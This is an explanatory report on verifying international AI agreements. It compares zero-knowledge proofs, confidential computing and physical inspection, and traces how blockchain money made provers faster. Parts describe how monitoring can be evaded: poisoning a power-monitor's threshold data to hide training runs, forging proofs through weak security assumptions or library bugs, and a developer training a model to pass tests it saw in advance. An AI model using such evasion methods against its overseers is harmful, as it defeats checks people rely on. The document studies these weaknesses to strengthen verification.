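# Commercial demand and the maturity of zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing for AI verification

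## What AI verification needs and how private markets can supply it

AI verification means giving parties who do not trust an AI developer evidence they can check about how it trained or ran its models. Most of the interest in it comes from proposals to limit AI development by agreement. A company or state that holds back wants to know that its rivals are holding back too, without opening its own data centres to them in exchange. Talks between the United States and China have so far had more modest aims. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments were preparing in November 2026 to discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet operational.

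Suppose, though, that two rival states did sign something narrow. Each names one large data centre. There it may run AI models that have passed agreed tests, and it may not train new ones. (*Training* adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour; running the finished model to answer requests is *inference*.) Each state now has to show the other that it keeps the rule, without handing over weights, training data or customers' requests. The state whose data centre is in question is the inspected party and the other is the inspecting party, and they swap roles for the second building. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives both halves of this rule as examples of claims that states might want to check: that certain chips do only inference, and that the model on them has passed certain tests. (Amodo builds verification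 hardware, so it has a stake in the demand.)

Checking compliance with the rule takes two kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared computing from checks for undeclared computing. For the declared part, the inspecting party wants to confirm that a data centre's outputs came from an approved model. It also wants to confirm that the chips did nothing else, which is harder because no single record can prove that, and someone has to account for the data centre's whole computing capacity. A state could also cheat in a secret data centre. Finding one requires satellites and intelligence services, and tools for checking known data centres help little.

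Both the evaluator and the developer have information to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of whether a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions beforehand can teach its model to pass. Each additional inspection of a developer's systems also reveals some confidential information. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a similar problem in the 1963 test-ban talks, when Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

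A ban on training alone may also protect less over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may blur as developers get more capability from computation done when a model is used.

### What the inspecting party has to trust

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Sorting them by what the inspecting party has to trust is more useful for someone deciding where to spend money, and it gives three routes: cryptographic proof, attestation by secure hardware, and inspection.

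A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. In the example, the inspected party (the prover) would first publish a commitment to the approved weights, a short string computed from the weights that fixes them without disclosing them. Later it would prove that the model with those weights gave a certain output for a certain input, and the inspecting party (the verifier) would check the proof on its own computer. The inspecting party does not have to trust the chips, but it does have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, and to know that the committed weights are the ones that passed the tests. The main difficulty is that such proofs are slow to produce. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a workshop it held with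 the Center for AI Safety, reports that their overhead has historically been many orders of magnitude greater than the inference itself. A proof also covers only the computation that someone chose to prove, so it does not show what other machines are doing.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operator. *Confidential computing* means running workloads in TEEs to protect data while it is in use. *Attestation* relies on the chip to sign a statement of which code and configuration it is running. The chips in the example could attest that they had loaded an approved model and software that only serves it. The inspecting party then has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and whoever looks after the signing keys. It also has to trust that nobody has physically tampered with the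 chips, which sit in the inspected party's building. Attestation already works in less adversarial settings. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides used attestation to approve the code before encrypted weights and prompts entered a secure enclave, so Google kept its weights secret and the evaluators kept their questions secret.

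Inspection methods include network taps, power meters and other physical sensors, site visits, and recomputation, in which inspectors re-run a sample of recorded workloads on trusted equipment and compare the results. None of these methods relies on reports that the inspected party's chips generate about themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on the link between the data centre and the outside world. The tap records a hash (a short fingerprint) and a time for all traffic, and the operator must later produce declared workloads that account for it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that inspectors can reproduce the results of modern inference software to the last bit if they know a list of key factors, so an operator who cheats cannot blame a mismatch on rounding. The inspecting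 party must trust its own instruments and the guards and seals around them, while the inspected party must trust that the instruments carry no secrets out.

### Maturity has several parts

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates TEE-based attestation of inference as "near-term" because its infrastructure is production-grade. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that no AI verification technology is mature, and it included more robust forms of confidential computing in that assessment. Both statements can be true because "mature" covers at least four things that improve at different rates: speed and cost, security against the relevant adversary, deployment at scale, and independent testing.

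Speed and cost are the easiest requirements to measure. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects acceptance to depend on a system costing less than roughly 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Sampling can bring an expensive method under such a limit. If proving an answer costs ten thousand times as much as producing it, then proving one answer in a million, chosen at random after the operator has committed to its records, adds 1% to the cost of producing the answers. But sampling also weakens security, because at that rate an operator that used an unapproved model for a million answers would escape detection about 37% of the time.

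Whether that is good enough depends on the adversary. A bank that rents confidential computing worries about hackers, dishonest staff and perhaps the cloud provider itself. Cankaya's worst case is a government that works with all its domestic companies, owns the building and can practise attacks on copies of the equipment. Harack thinks that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that its designers did not build it to withstand great powers. Verification also doesn't need to be perfect. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a *covert adversary*, which cheats only if it expects to go undetected. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, the threat of detection deters cheating when *p* × *C* > *G*. A 63% chance of exposure might deter a state that would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed.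 It would be less likely to deter a state that expects a decisive lead from cheating, or one that can pass off the discrepancy as a malfunction.

Deployment at scale means that the equipment is already installed and engineers know how to run it. Secure hardware is well ahead on this count. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of the relevant chip features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. But these features are still some way from a service that an inspector could use. *Beyond Training* reports that the main AI services of Google and Amazon do not let customers run inference inside a TEE, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document any such offering. It predicts that providers could close the gap within two or three years if a regulator required it.

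Independent testing is the easiest part of AI verification to overlook, and an early power-monitoring experiment shows why it matters. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. He fitted a model to the permitted work alone and had it flag anything unlike that work. Over a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. He then attacked his own method by adding eighteen five-second stretches of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold. This was enough to reduce detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, and no alarm sounded. Kimpson found this weakness himself, on one chip with one small model, and did not test an opponent who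 tunes the evasion to the detector. The field mostly lacks tests against such opponents. One exception is a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing operates, according to Amodo, where a government-funded red team (a group whose job is to break the system) controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

Commercial demand can therefore improve some aspects of a technology's maturity without improving others. Cloud customers pay for confidential computing that is fast and widely available, but few pay for protection against a state that owns the machine. Blockchain companies pay for faster zero-knowledge proofs, but of computations that look rather different from a neural network.

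### Spillover, transfer share and additionality

In economics, a *spillover* is a benefit to one purpose from money spent on another. For example, a supermarket chain might build a road to its new warehouse that also lets a nearby village's ambulance travel faster. If the chain spends $10 million, of which $6 million goes to the stretch the ambulance uses and $4 million to loading bays, the *transfer share* is 60%. For AI verification, the transfer share is the fraction of commercial spending on a technology that also advances its use in verification.

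Now the village has $1 million of its own. If it gives the money to the chain for a road that the chain would have built anyway, the ambulance arrives no sooner. The grant has no *additionality*, which is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the village instead paves the last half-mile from the warehouse to the clinic, which no lorry uses, nearly all of the grant is additional, but the half-mile is worth paving only because the chain's road connects to it.

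These ideas are easy to confuse. A transfer share of 5% on $1 billion of commercial spending would amount to $50 million of useful progress, which could well be more than any funder plans to spend on verification. That would be a good reason to use the technology, but whether another $1 million for the same companies would change what they do depends on what they would have paid for themselves. An average can also mislead, since even a transfer share of 60% is of little use if the missing 40% includes a component that verification can't work without.

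### Where the money should go

Markets, then, already fund two of the three routes, for reasons of their own. Where should money meant for AI verification go?

AI verification could build on technology that markets have already matured. Harack argues that confidential computing is probably enough to get verification started. He points to a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private, and he thinks others could apply the approach at scale today. The hardware exists and companies already maintain it. Companies may also have a commercial reason to do some of the remaining work. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which model version is running as tractable and commercially useful, and notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype. Peigné-Lefebvre,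 Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models. If they are right, a modest grant could make use of years of engineering that others have already done.

The other answer is to fund what markets neglect. IFP estimates, optimistically by its own account, that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It says most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes and are too far from commercialisation for industry to finish alone. Cankaya adds that commercial progress may not help where it matters most, because rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to defend against foreign governments, or against their own. His design starts with network taps and recomputation and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a later option. Some of the neglected methods are cheap. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026),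 in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculate that a meter taking two readings a second on a facility's power supply could detect at least 96% of training runs that an operator made no effort to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Their data came from a simulation, so someone would still have to pay to install a meter in a real data centre to learn how well it works there.

Both answers depend on when states reach an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. If an agreement comes sooner, states will have to use existing tools. That could favour the secure chips already installed in data centres, but it could also favour cruder tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)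 expects low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification in the near future.

The two camps want some of the same things. For the most sensitive secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre overseen by both parties to a treaty, which no cloud customer has ordered. IFP suggests prizes for faster cryptographic proofs. They differ more over what additional funding would achieve. If commercial secure hardware needs only a little more engineering to meet the needs of a treaty, a grant can close the gap at modest cost. But the gap may instead come from who makes the chips and who owns the data centre, which better engineering by the same vendors would not change.

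## How blockchain scaling paid for faster zero-knowledge proofs

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers keep together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a new block of transactions appears every 12 seconds. Each full node (a computer that keeps its own copy of the ledger) repeats every transaction in the block to check the result. The people who run nodes therefore don't have to trust one another, but the network can process only as many transactions as an ordinary node can repeat. A higher limit would push out people who run nodes at home.

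One computer, the prover, runs the block and proves that it did so correctly. The other nodes check the proof instead of repeating the transactions. Making the proof takes much more work than running the block, but only one prover has to do it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that proving takes 1,000 times as much work as running the block and that checking takes almost none. In a network of 10,000 nodes, the total work would fall from the equivalent of 10,000 runs of the block to about 1,000.

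Unlike a blockchain, a treaty with a single inspecting party does not have many checkers over which to spread the cost of producing a proof. Its parties would want proofs mainly to keep the inputs secret, which many blockchain customers do not need because Ethereum's transactions are public anyway. These customers pay for a *succinct proof*, which takes much less computation to check than redoing the original work. Many products sold as "ZK" provide only that and do not hide the inputs.

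### What a rollup saves

Much of the demand for zero-knowledge proofs has come from rollups, which process transactions off the main chain and post a summary there. An *optimistic rollup* posts the summary without a proof and gives anyone several days to challenge it, so customers have to wait to move money back to the main chain. A *ZK rollup* also posts a proof that the summary is correct, so it can skip the challenge period. According to CryptoPotato's *Coinbase’s Ethereum Layer 2, Base to Upgrade to Zero-Knowledge Proofs via SP1*, the rollup Base, which holds about $12 billion, is switching from an optimistic design to one with proofs and expects this to shorten the wait to about a day.

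For a ZK rollup, the cost of a transaction is roughly

(*P* + *V*) / *n* + *d*

where *P* is the cost of proving a batch of transactions, *V* is what the main chain charges to check the proof, *n* is the number of transactions in the batch, and *d* is the cost of posting one transaction's data. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | Proving (*P*) | Checking (*V*) | Transactions (*n*) | Data (*d*) | Cost per transaction |
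|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $25 | 5,000 | 0.1¢ | 2.6¢ |
| Batch twice as large | $200 | $25 | 10,000 | 0.1¢ | 2.35¢ |
| Proving ten times cheaper | $10 | $25 | 5,000 | 0.1¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Ten times cheaper again | $1 | $25 | 5,000 | 0.1¢ | 0.62¢ |

Larger batches spread the checking fee over more transactions, but they do little to lower the proving cost per transaction, because twice as many transactions take about twice as much work to prove. Only a better prover lowers that cost. At a million transactions a day, the first tenfold improvement saves this hypothetical rollup $18,000 a day, or about $6.6 million a year. The second saves $1,800 a day. The financial incentive to make proofs cheaper is therefore strong at first, but it weakens once other costs dominate, and it shrinks in proportion to any fall in traffic.

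### Where the money came from

Investors paid for most of this long before rollups realized the savings. Succinct, the startup whose prover Base chose, raised $55 million in 2024 in a round led by the crypto investment firm Paradigm, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. In 2025 the company announced its own token, PROVE, for a network where customers can buy proofs from anyone who offers to make them. Some of the $55 million will have gone to sales, operations and the network, so the round contributed less than the full amount to better proofs.

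Prizes brought in less money, but their terms suited outsiders better. In 2022 a group of blockchain companies launched ZPrize, a contest for faster proof components, and promised $7 million in an announcement on Business Wire. ZPrize's page from that spring listed 20 sponsors and about $6 million in pledges, and each sponsor defined the prize it paid for. According to VentureBeat, the sponsors included the Ethereum Foundation (the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development) and companies that build rollups and provers.

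According to *ZPrize 2023 Announcement* in The Rollup, the organisers' newsletter, ZPrize entrants competed for more than $7 million, improved on the starting code by an average factor of more than five, and published every submission as open source. The winners received less than that, $4.415 million for 32 submissions, according to Shakyawar (2022) in *ZPrize Awards $4.4M To Foster Zero-knowledge Proofs*.

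Results also varied widely around the average. One contest concerned multi-scalar multiplication, then a major bottleneck in proving, which multiplies each of many points on an elliptic curve by its own number and adds the results. LambdaClass' *ZPrize* explains that graphics chips (GPUs) suit the task because a program can break the large sum into small ones and compute them in parallel. The two joint winners on GPUs beat the baseline by well over a factor of two, according to The Rollup's *Newsletter #7* (2023). The contest returned for the 2023 edition with a purse of 500,000 credits in the token of the blockchain Aleo. The easy gains had gone by then, and the winner improved on the new benchmark by 17.5%, if a news item that Binance (2024) reposted is right.

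That edition also included a complete application. Two teams shared $500,000 for proving that 50 digital signatures were valid, which took around ten minutes on a laptop, according to zkSecurity's *ZPrize Came To An End! Who And How Did They Win $500,000?*

### How the money became speed

Early zero-knowledge proofs required engineers to build a mathematical circuit by hand for each program. A *zkVM* removes most of that labour by proving that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly, instruction by instruction. It runs the program and records each step in a large table of numbers. It then encodes the table's columns as polynomials and commits to them with hashes, which prevents it from changing them later. Finally, it answers random spot checks on whether the rows follow the processor's rules. Each of these stages now takes less computation than it used to.

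Some of the speedup came from using smaller numbers. Proofs built on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits. On a 32-bit processor, each number fills eight machine words, and multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 64 word multiplications. Many zkVMs instead work with remainders after division by a small prime, such as 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1. Each remainder fits in one word, so multiplying two of them takes one multiplication before the division. But a set this small offers only about two billion possible random challenges, which a dishonest prover could guess too easily. Provers therefore draw the challenges from a larger set, where each element is made of several small numbers, and use single-word arithmetic for the rest.

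These provers rely on hashes and need little multi-scalar multiplication, except when they wrap the finished proof in a smaller elliptic-curve proof. So part of the ZPrize money went toward speeding up an operation that the fastest provers later mostly stopped using. A funder who picks a component to improve also risks that later provers will barely use it.

New mathematics also made proofs faster. Succinct built a proof system from scratch around multilinear polynomials, which it says waste less space in the table. In the company's own tests, reported in *SP1 Hypercube*, the new system showed up to a fivefold improvement over its previous one on heavy computations, but only up to twofold on Ethereum blocks. Hardware made a larger difference. Mopro, a project that builds proving tools for phones, attributes a roughly 79-fold drop in average proving times between January 2025 and January 2026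 to server GPUs. Its figures come from Ethproofs, a public dashboard funded by the Ethereum Foundation, where teams report results from their own machines.

Much of the code is open source. The company Axiom, for example, publishes its zkVM, OpenVM, under licences that let anyone reuse it, including for proofs about things other than payments.

### The race to prove Ethereum in real time

Rollups were only part of the market. The Ethereum Foundation also wants nodes on the main chain to check proofs instead of repeating blocks, which requires a proof before the next block arrives. By its account, in Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, proving time fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, a factor of 60, and costs fell 45-fold. Provers could handle 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on the target hardware. (The 16 seconds and the ten must describe different provers, dates or machines,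 and the post does not say which.)

Other summaries of 2025 disagree with these numbers and with one another. *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗* (ethpanda) reports that Ethproofs times improved fivefold and costs fifteenfold over the year, but also that the cost of a proof fell from $1.69 to under a cent, a factor of more than 150. It seems safe to say that proving became tens of times cheaper, though the exact factor depends on the starting point.

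The hardware needed shows the trend more plainly, although the figures come from the developers:

- In May 2025 Succinct reported proving 93% of blocks in under 12 seconds, with an average of 10.3 seconds. The Block says the test used 200 Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. Succinct estimated that about 160 would do, in a cluster costing $300,000 to $400,000. The timing left out the step of fetching the data that the prover needs.
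- Later that year the company needed only 16 of the newer RTX 5090 cards to prove 99.7% of a sample of 954 blocks in under 12 seconds, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*.
- In July 2026 four RTX 5090s were enough. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, gives an average of 5.0 seconds over 7,200 blocks for OpenVM 2.1 Preview, with 99% of blocks done within 9.7 seconds. Axiom advises against using the preview version in production.

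The first test used about 2,060 card-seconds per block (the number of cards multiplied by the average seconds) and the last used about 20, a hundredfold fall in 14 months. Some of that fall came from the newer card.

Ethereum itself does not yet depend on these proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an engineer at the Ethereum Foundation was running OpenVM on Sepolia, a test network, and had generated more than 36,000 proofs in six to seven seconds each. The validators, the nodes that vote on blocks, were still running the transactions themselves.

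### The security that speed records left out

Cryptographers use bits to measure how hard a proof is to forge, which a dashboard of times and costs does not show. At 100 bits of security, a forger needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Until late 2025, many of the fastest provers reached their advertised number of bits only by assuming an unproven mathematical conjecture.

The conjecture concerns the spot checks. Before committing to its table, the prover stretches it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a forged table differs from every valid encoding in many places. The *rate*, ρ, is the original length divided by the stretched length. If a forged table differs from every valid encoding in at least a fraction δ of its positions, a random check misses the forgery with probability at most 1 − δ, and *q* checks all miss it with probability at most (1 − δ)^*q*. A designer who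 can assume a larger δ needs fewer checks, which makes the proof shorter.

Take ρ = ½, a code that doubles the length of the table. The mathematics guarantees that the test works for δ up to about 1 − √ρ, or 0.29. Designers assumed that it went on working almost up to 1 − ρ, or 0.5. At 0.5 each check halves the forger's chance of success and so adds one bit, and 100 checks give 100 bits. At 0.29 each check adds only half a bit, and the same security takes 200 checks. (Real systems have further sources of error and further safeguards, but this is the core of the trade.)

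In November 2025, three papers released within about a week showed that part of the assumed range is unsafe. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved versions of the conjecture behind several widely used proof systems. Crites and Stewart both work for the Web3 Foundation, so blockchain money also paid for finding the flaw. Kadianakis warns that an advertised 100 bits of security might really be 80, which would mean a forgery takes about a million times less computation. A forged proof on Ethereum could create money from nothing. In the imagined treaty, it could certify that an approved model had produced an output that actually came from another model.

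The effect on the speed records was small. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, calculates that moving to fully proven settings doubles the size of the proof and the time to check it, as the example above suggests, but hardly changes the time to make it. A team that stays in the part of the range that nobody has proved or disproved faces an increase of only 2–3%. The podcast Zero Knowledge likewise describes the new results as only slightly degrading the conjectured security. But a team relying on the unproven range could lose more bits of security as further results appear. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions, which Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) set out in detail in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*.

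This fix could have come earlier, since it requires little extra computation from the prover. It does make proofs longer, which is a real drawback because they have to travel across Ethereum's network in time, but the delay was probably mainly due to competition that rewarded something other than security. Succinct stopped relying on the conjectures in its late-2025 version and advertised this as an advantage over its competitors, which suggests that the market will reward security once buyers can compare it.

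The Ethereum Foundation tried to make provers' security comparable by publishing soundcalc, a tool that estimates each prover's security from the latest proven results. It also set three milestones for 2026. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) later moved the last deadline forward from the end of the year. In the table, *recursion* means proving that other proofs are valid, which is how a prover merges the proofs of a block's many segments into one.

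| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | Measured, no minimum | No limit | All parts of the prover entered in soundcalc |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Outline of the recursion and why it is sound |
| Early December 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Formal argument that the recursion is sound |

Most public evidence on who met the milestones comes from the teams themselves. OpenVM has the clearest claim to meeting the second. Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, announced 100 bits of provable security in February, and by July the company also reported proofs under 300 kB. Proofs of that size would meet the third milestone's limit, but the milestone also requires 128 bits of security. According to ethpanda, another prover, Pico Prism, was still working towards 128 bits. CryptoSlate's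 *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* had doubted that every major team would meet the deadlines and suggested that some might quietly settle for less. At the start of November 2026, the third milestone's December deadline had not yet passed, and no public record showed that the field as a whole had met the first two milestones.

Provable security in this sense covers the mathematics but not mistakes in the code. Gunton (2026), in *Update on Project 7*, reported many bugs and departures from the processor standard across three zkVMs. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a critical bug that their company's AI auditing tool found in an OpenVM library. The code accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could "prove" a false equation. The underlying proof system was sound, and Axiom has fixed the library,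 but any program that relied on the library had been open to forgery. Some customers hedge against such failures. Base, for example, will combine its proofs with a TEE so that it doesn't rely on the cryptography alone.

Blockchain organisations have begun to fund security checks on zero-knowledge proof systems. Matter Labs, which builds the rollup ZKsync, hired the security firm Veridise for 21 person-weeks of work on its prover in early 2026, according to Veridise's *Matter Labs*. Axiom commissioned a four-phase audit of OpenVM 2.0, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation has a three-year programme for *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that code matches its specification. 蕃新聞's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026) gives the programme's funding as $20 million and reports that researchers had finished verifying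 a zkVM, leanVM, from end to end. leanVM was an easier target than a system meant to prove any program, because it is deliberately minimal and only combines signatures.

Even in a market with billions of dollars at stake, a nonprofit foundation was paying for much of the shared security work. It funded a common measure of security, research on open mathematical problems and much of the formal verification, while companies bought audits of their own products.

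### Whether the money will last

In October 2026 Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, declared the race for faster proofs won and asked teams to focus entirely on security. Coin-Turk's *Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum’da hız yarışının bittiğini açıkladı* lists his three aims: proving that the provers' mathematics matches Ethereum's specification, strictly limiting the cost of proving a block of a given size, and securing the proof system itself.

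One month's fall in price is weak evidence about research budgets, but the business depends more on crypto prices than on sales of proofs. Ethereum produces about 2.6 million blocks a year. If a proof cost $1.69 at the start of 2025, proving every block once would now cost between $26,000 and $300,000 a year, depending on which of the conflicting estimates of the fall in cost is right. Even $300,000 is less than 1% of a $55 million funding round. MPost's *Ethereum Plans Major Shift To Zero‑Knowledge Proofs For Block Validation In 2026* (2026) reports that developers have discussed requiring several independent proofs per block, but this would only multiply the cost by a small number. Investors must have been betting on much more traffic, on other customers or on the value of tokens, and all three bets look worse when crypto markets are weak. The Ethereum Foundation is also exposed to weak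 markets because it holds much of its wealth in ether.

Ethereum's plans for growth, however, will sustain demand for faster provers for as long as the network pursues them. Ethereum limits each block to 60 million units of *gas*, its measure of computing work, and Sun says the next major upgrade aims for 200 million. The long-term goal is a billion units a second, or 12 billion per block, which is 200 times today's limit. Today's provers can keep up with current blocks but are far too slow for blocks that large.

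If funding stopped, a verification project could still build on the published algorithms and open code. The audits, bug fixes and formal verification would be harder to replace because they are slow, they need the same few specialists year after year, and each large change to a prover means redoing part of the work.

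## What carries over from blockchain proofs to neural networks

Running a neural network is a computation like any other, so Ethereum's provers could in principle prove it, but the fastest provers for AI are separate systems. They reuse some parts of blockchain work almost unchanged, adapt others, and need a few that blockchain customers had little reason to pay for.

### The proof of one layer

Most language models are *transformers*, stacks of nearly identical layers. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each one. Each layer multiplies the activations by large matrices of weights. Between these multiplications, it applies a few non-linear functions, such as the softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent prover for such models in enough detail to examine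 each part of a layer. Its main example is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers and 32.5 billion weights.

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that *C* = *AB*, where *A* has *m* rows and *k* columns and *B* has *k* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the product would take *mkn* multiplications. A cheaper check starts with random coefficients, some for the rows of *C* and some for its columns. The prover uses them to combine all the entries of *C* into one number, *v*. If *C* is right, then

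*v* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*b*ₖ

where each *a* combines one column of *A* using the row coefficients, and each *b* combines one row of *B* using the column coefficients. A single wrong entry in *C* almost certainly makes the equation false. Computing the *a*s and *b*s takes about *mk* + *kn* multiplications. For 4,096 tokens and one of Qwen's larger matrices (5,120 by 27,648), that is 163 million multiplications instead of 580 billion.

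The *sumcheck protocol* then proves the sum itself. In each round the prover sends a short polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms. After 13 rounds the 5,120 terms have shrunk to one, and the prover only has to justify one value derived from *A* and one derived from *B*. In Sable's number system, a false sum passes these rounds with probability at most about 2⁻¹¹⁹. The prover justifies the value from the weights by opening a commitment, and the value from the activations by proving the model's previous step. It works backwards this way from the model's output to its input.

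This idea originated outside blockchains. Solberg traces sumcheck to a 1992 paper, and its efficient use for matrix products to one that Justin Thaler published in 2013, two years before Ethereum launched. But blockchain companies later paid for fast code, and on two basic operations that code is about as good as Sable, which was written specially for AI. On the same GPU, a sumcheck over 16.8 million terms took 1.17 milliseconds with the library behind Succinct's prover and 1.50 with Sable, whose time includes generating the random challenges. Applying the error-correcting code took 10.2 milliseconds with the library and 6.1 with Sable.

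Non-linear functions don't break down into a few multiplications, so provers handle them with *lookups*. The prover and verifier agree on a table that lists every allowed input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. Lookups did come from blockchain work. Researchers at the blockchain company Aztec published an early method, Plookup, in 2020, and Sable uses a 2022 successor called LogUp.

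LogUp needed adapting, though. It adds up 1/(*Z* − *a*) for every value *a* that the prover looked up, where *Z* is a random number, and compares the total with a matching total for the table. Like a zkVM, it works with remainders after division by a prime *p*. If a dishonest prover looks up the same false value *p* times, its contribution is *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which leaves a remainder of zero, so the false value disappears from the total. Sable's *p* is about 2.1 billion, and proving 4,096 tokens takes about 108 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 chunks, each with fewer than *p* lookups, so that no value can be repeated *p* times within a chunk.

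For commitments, AI provers use the same kind of error-correcting codes and hashes as zkVMs. The security research carries over as well. Sable relies only on the proven part of the mathematics that cryptographers re-examined in late 2025, and Solberg calculates 103 bits of security. (Thirty of those bits come from a puzzle that the prover must solve for each attempt.)

Blockchain practice doesn't adequately protect secret model weights. Each block contains new data, but a model's weights stay the same for months, so every proof opens the same commitment. Each Sable proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and after *T* proofs an observer holds about 1 − *e*^(−153*T*/2²²) of them. Because the code doubles the length of the data, half of the encoded values are enough to reconstruct the rest, and an observer would have half after about 19,000 proofs. A state that used Sable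 for a secret model would eventually reveal the model. Ethereum's provers didn't have to solve this problem because their inputs are public.

The inspecting party also has to fix the model's lookup tables and constants in advance, along with its weights. Solberg points out that a server that supplies its own tables and constants can choose what the model computes, even with the right weights. In a treaty, the two sides would have to agree on them when they approve the model.

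### Obstacles that neural networks add

A zkVM could run a neural network without any of this special design, but it would be very slow. Passing 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes at least 130 trillion multiplications. Each would need at least one row in the zkVM's table, and each row holds many numbers. Sable commits to 117 billion numbers for the same job, including the weights, because sumcheck doesn't require the individual multiplications to be written down. Developers could add a special circuit for matrix products to a zkVM, as they already do for hashes, but most of the proving work would then happen in that circuit. The roughly hundredfold fall in the hardware needed to prove an Ethereum block is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware is needed to prove a model.

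General-purpose circuits have a similar problem. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves models layer by layer with Halo2, a proof system first built for the cryptocurrency Zcash. Wang measured complete layers up to a width of 128 activations per token. At a width of 256, the circuit needed more than the computer's 64 GB of memory. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a width of 768, and Qwen2.5-32B has a width of 5,120.

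Another difficulty is that proofs use exact whole numbers, while AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which they round at every step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on the software and on how many requests the chip handles at once. One small change can make the model choose a different token, and every later token may then differ too. Sable avoids this by replacing the model with an integer version in which every rounding follows a fixed rule.

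The integer version is a slightly different and slightly worse model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it answers 81.8% of questions correctly, against 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scores 88.0%, against 88.6%. Ordinary 8-bit versions of the same model lose at most 0.2 points on MMLU. Solberg estimates that using more precise numbers in one step of each layer would recover about a third of the loss in word prediction but make proving take 30% to 68% longer. For a treaty, the loss of quality probably matters less than the change in the model, because the safety tests would have to cover the integer version and the data centre would have to serve that version to everyone.

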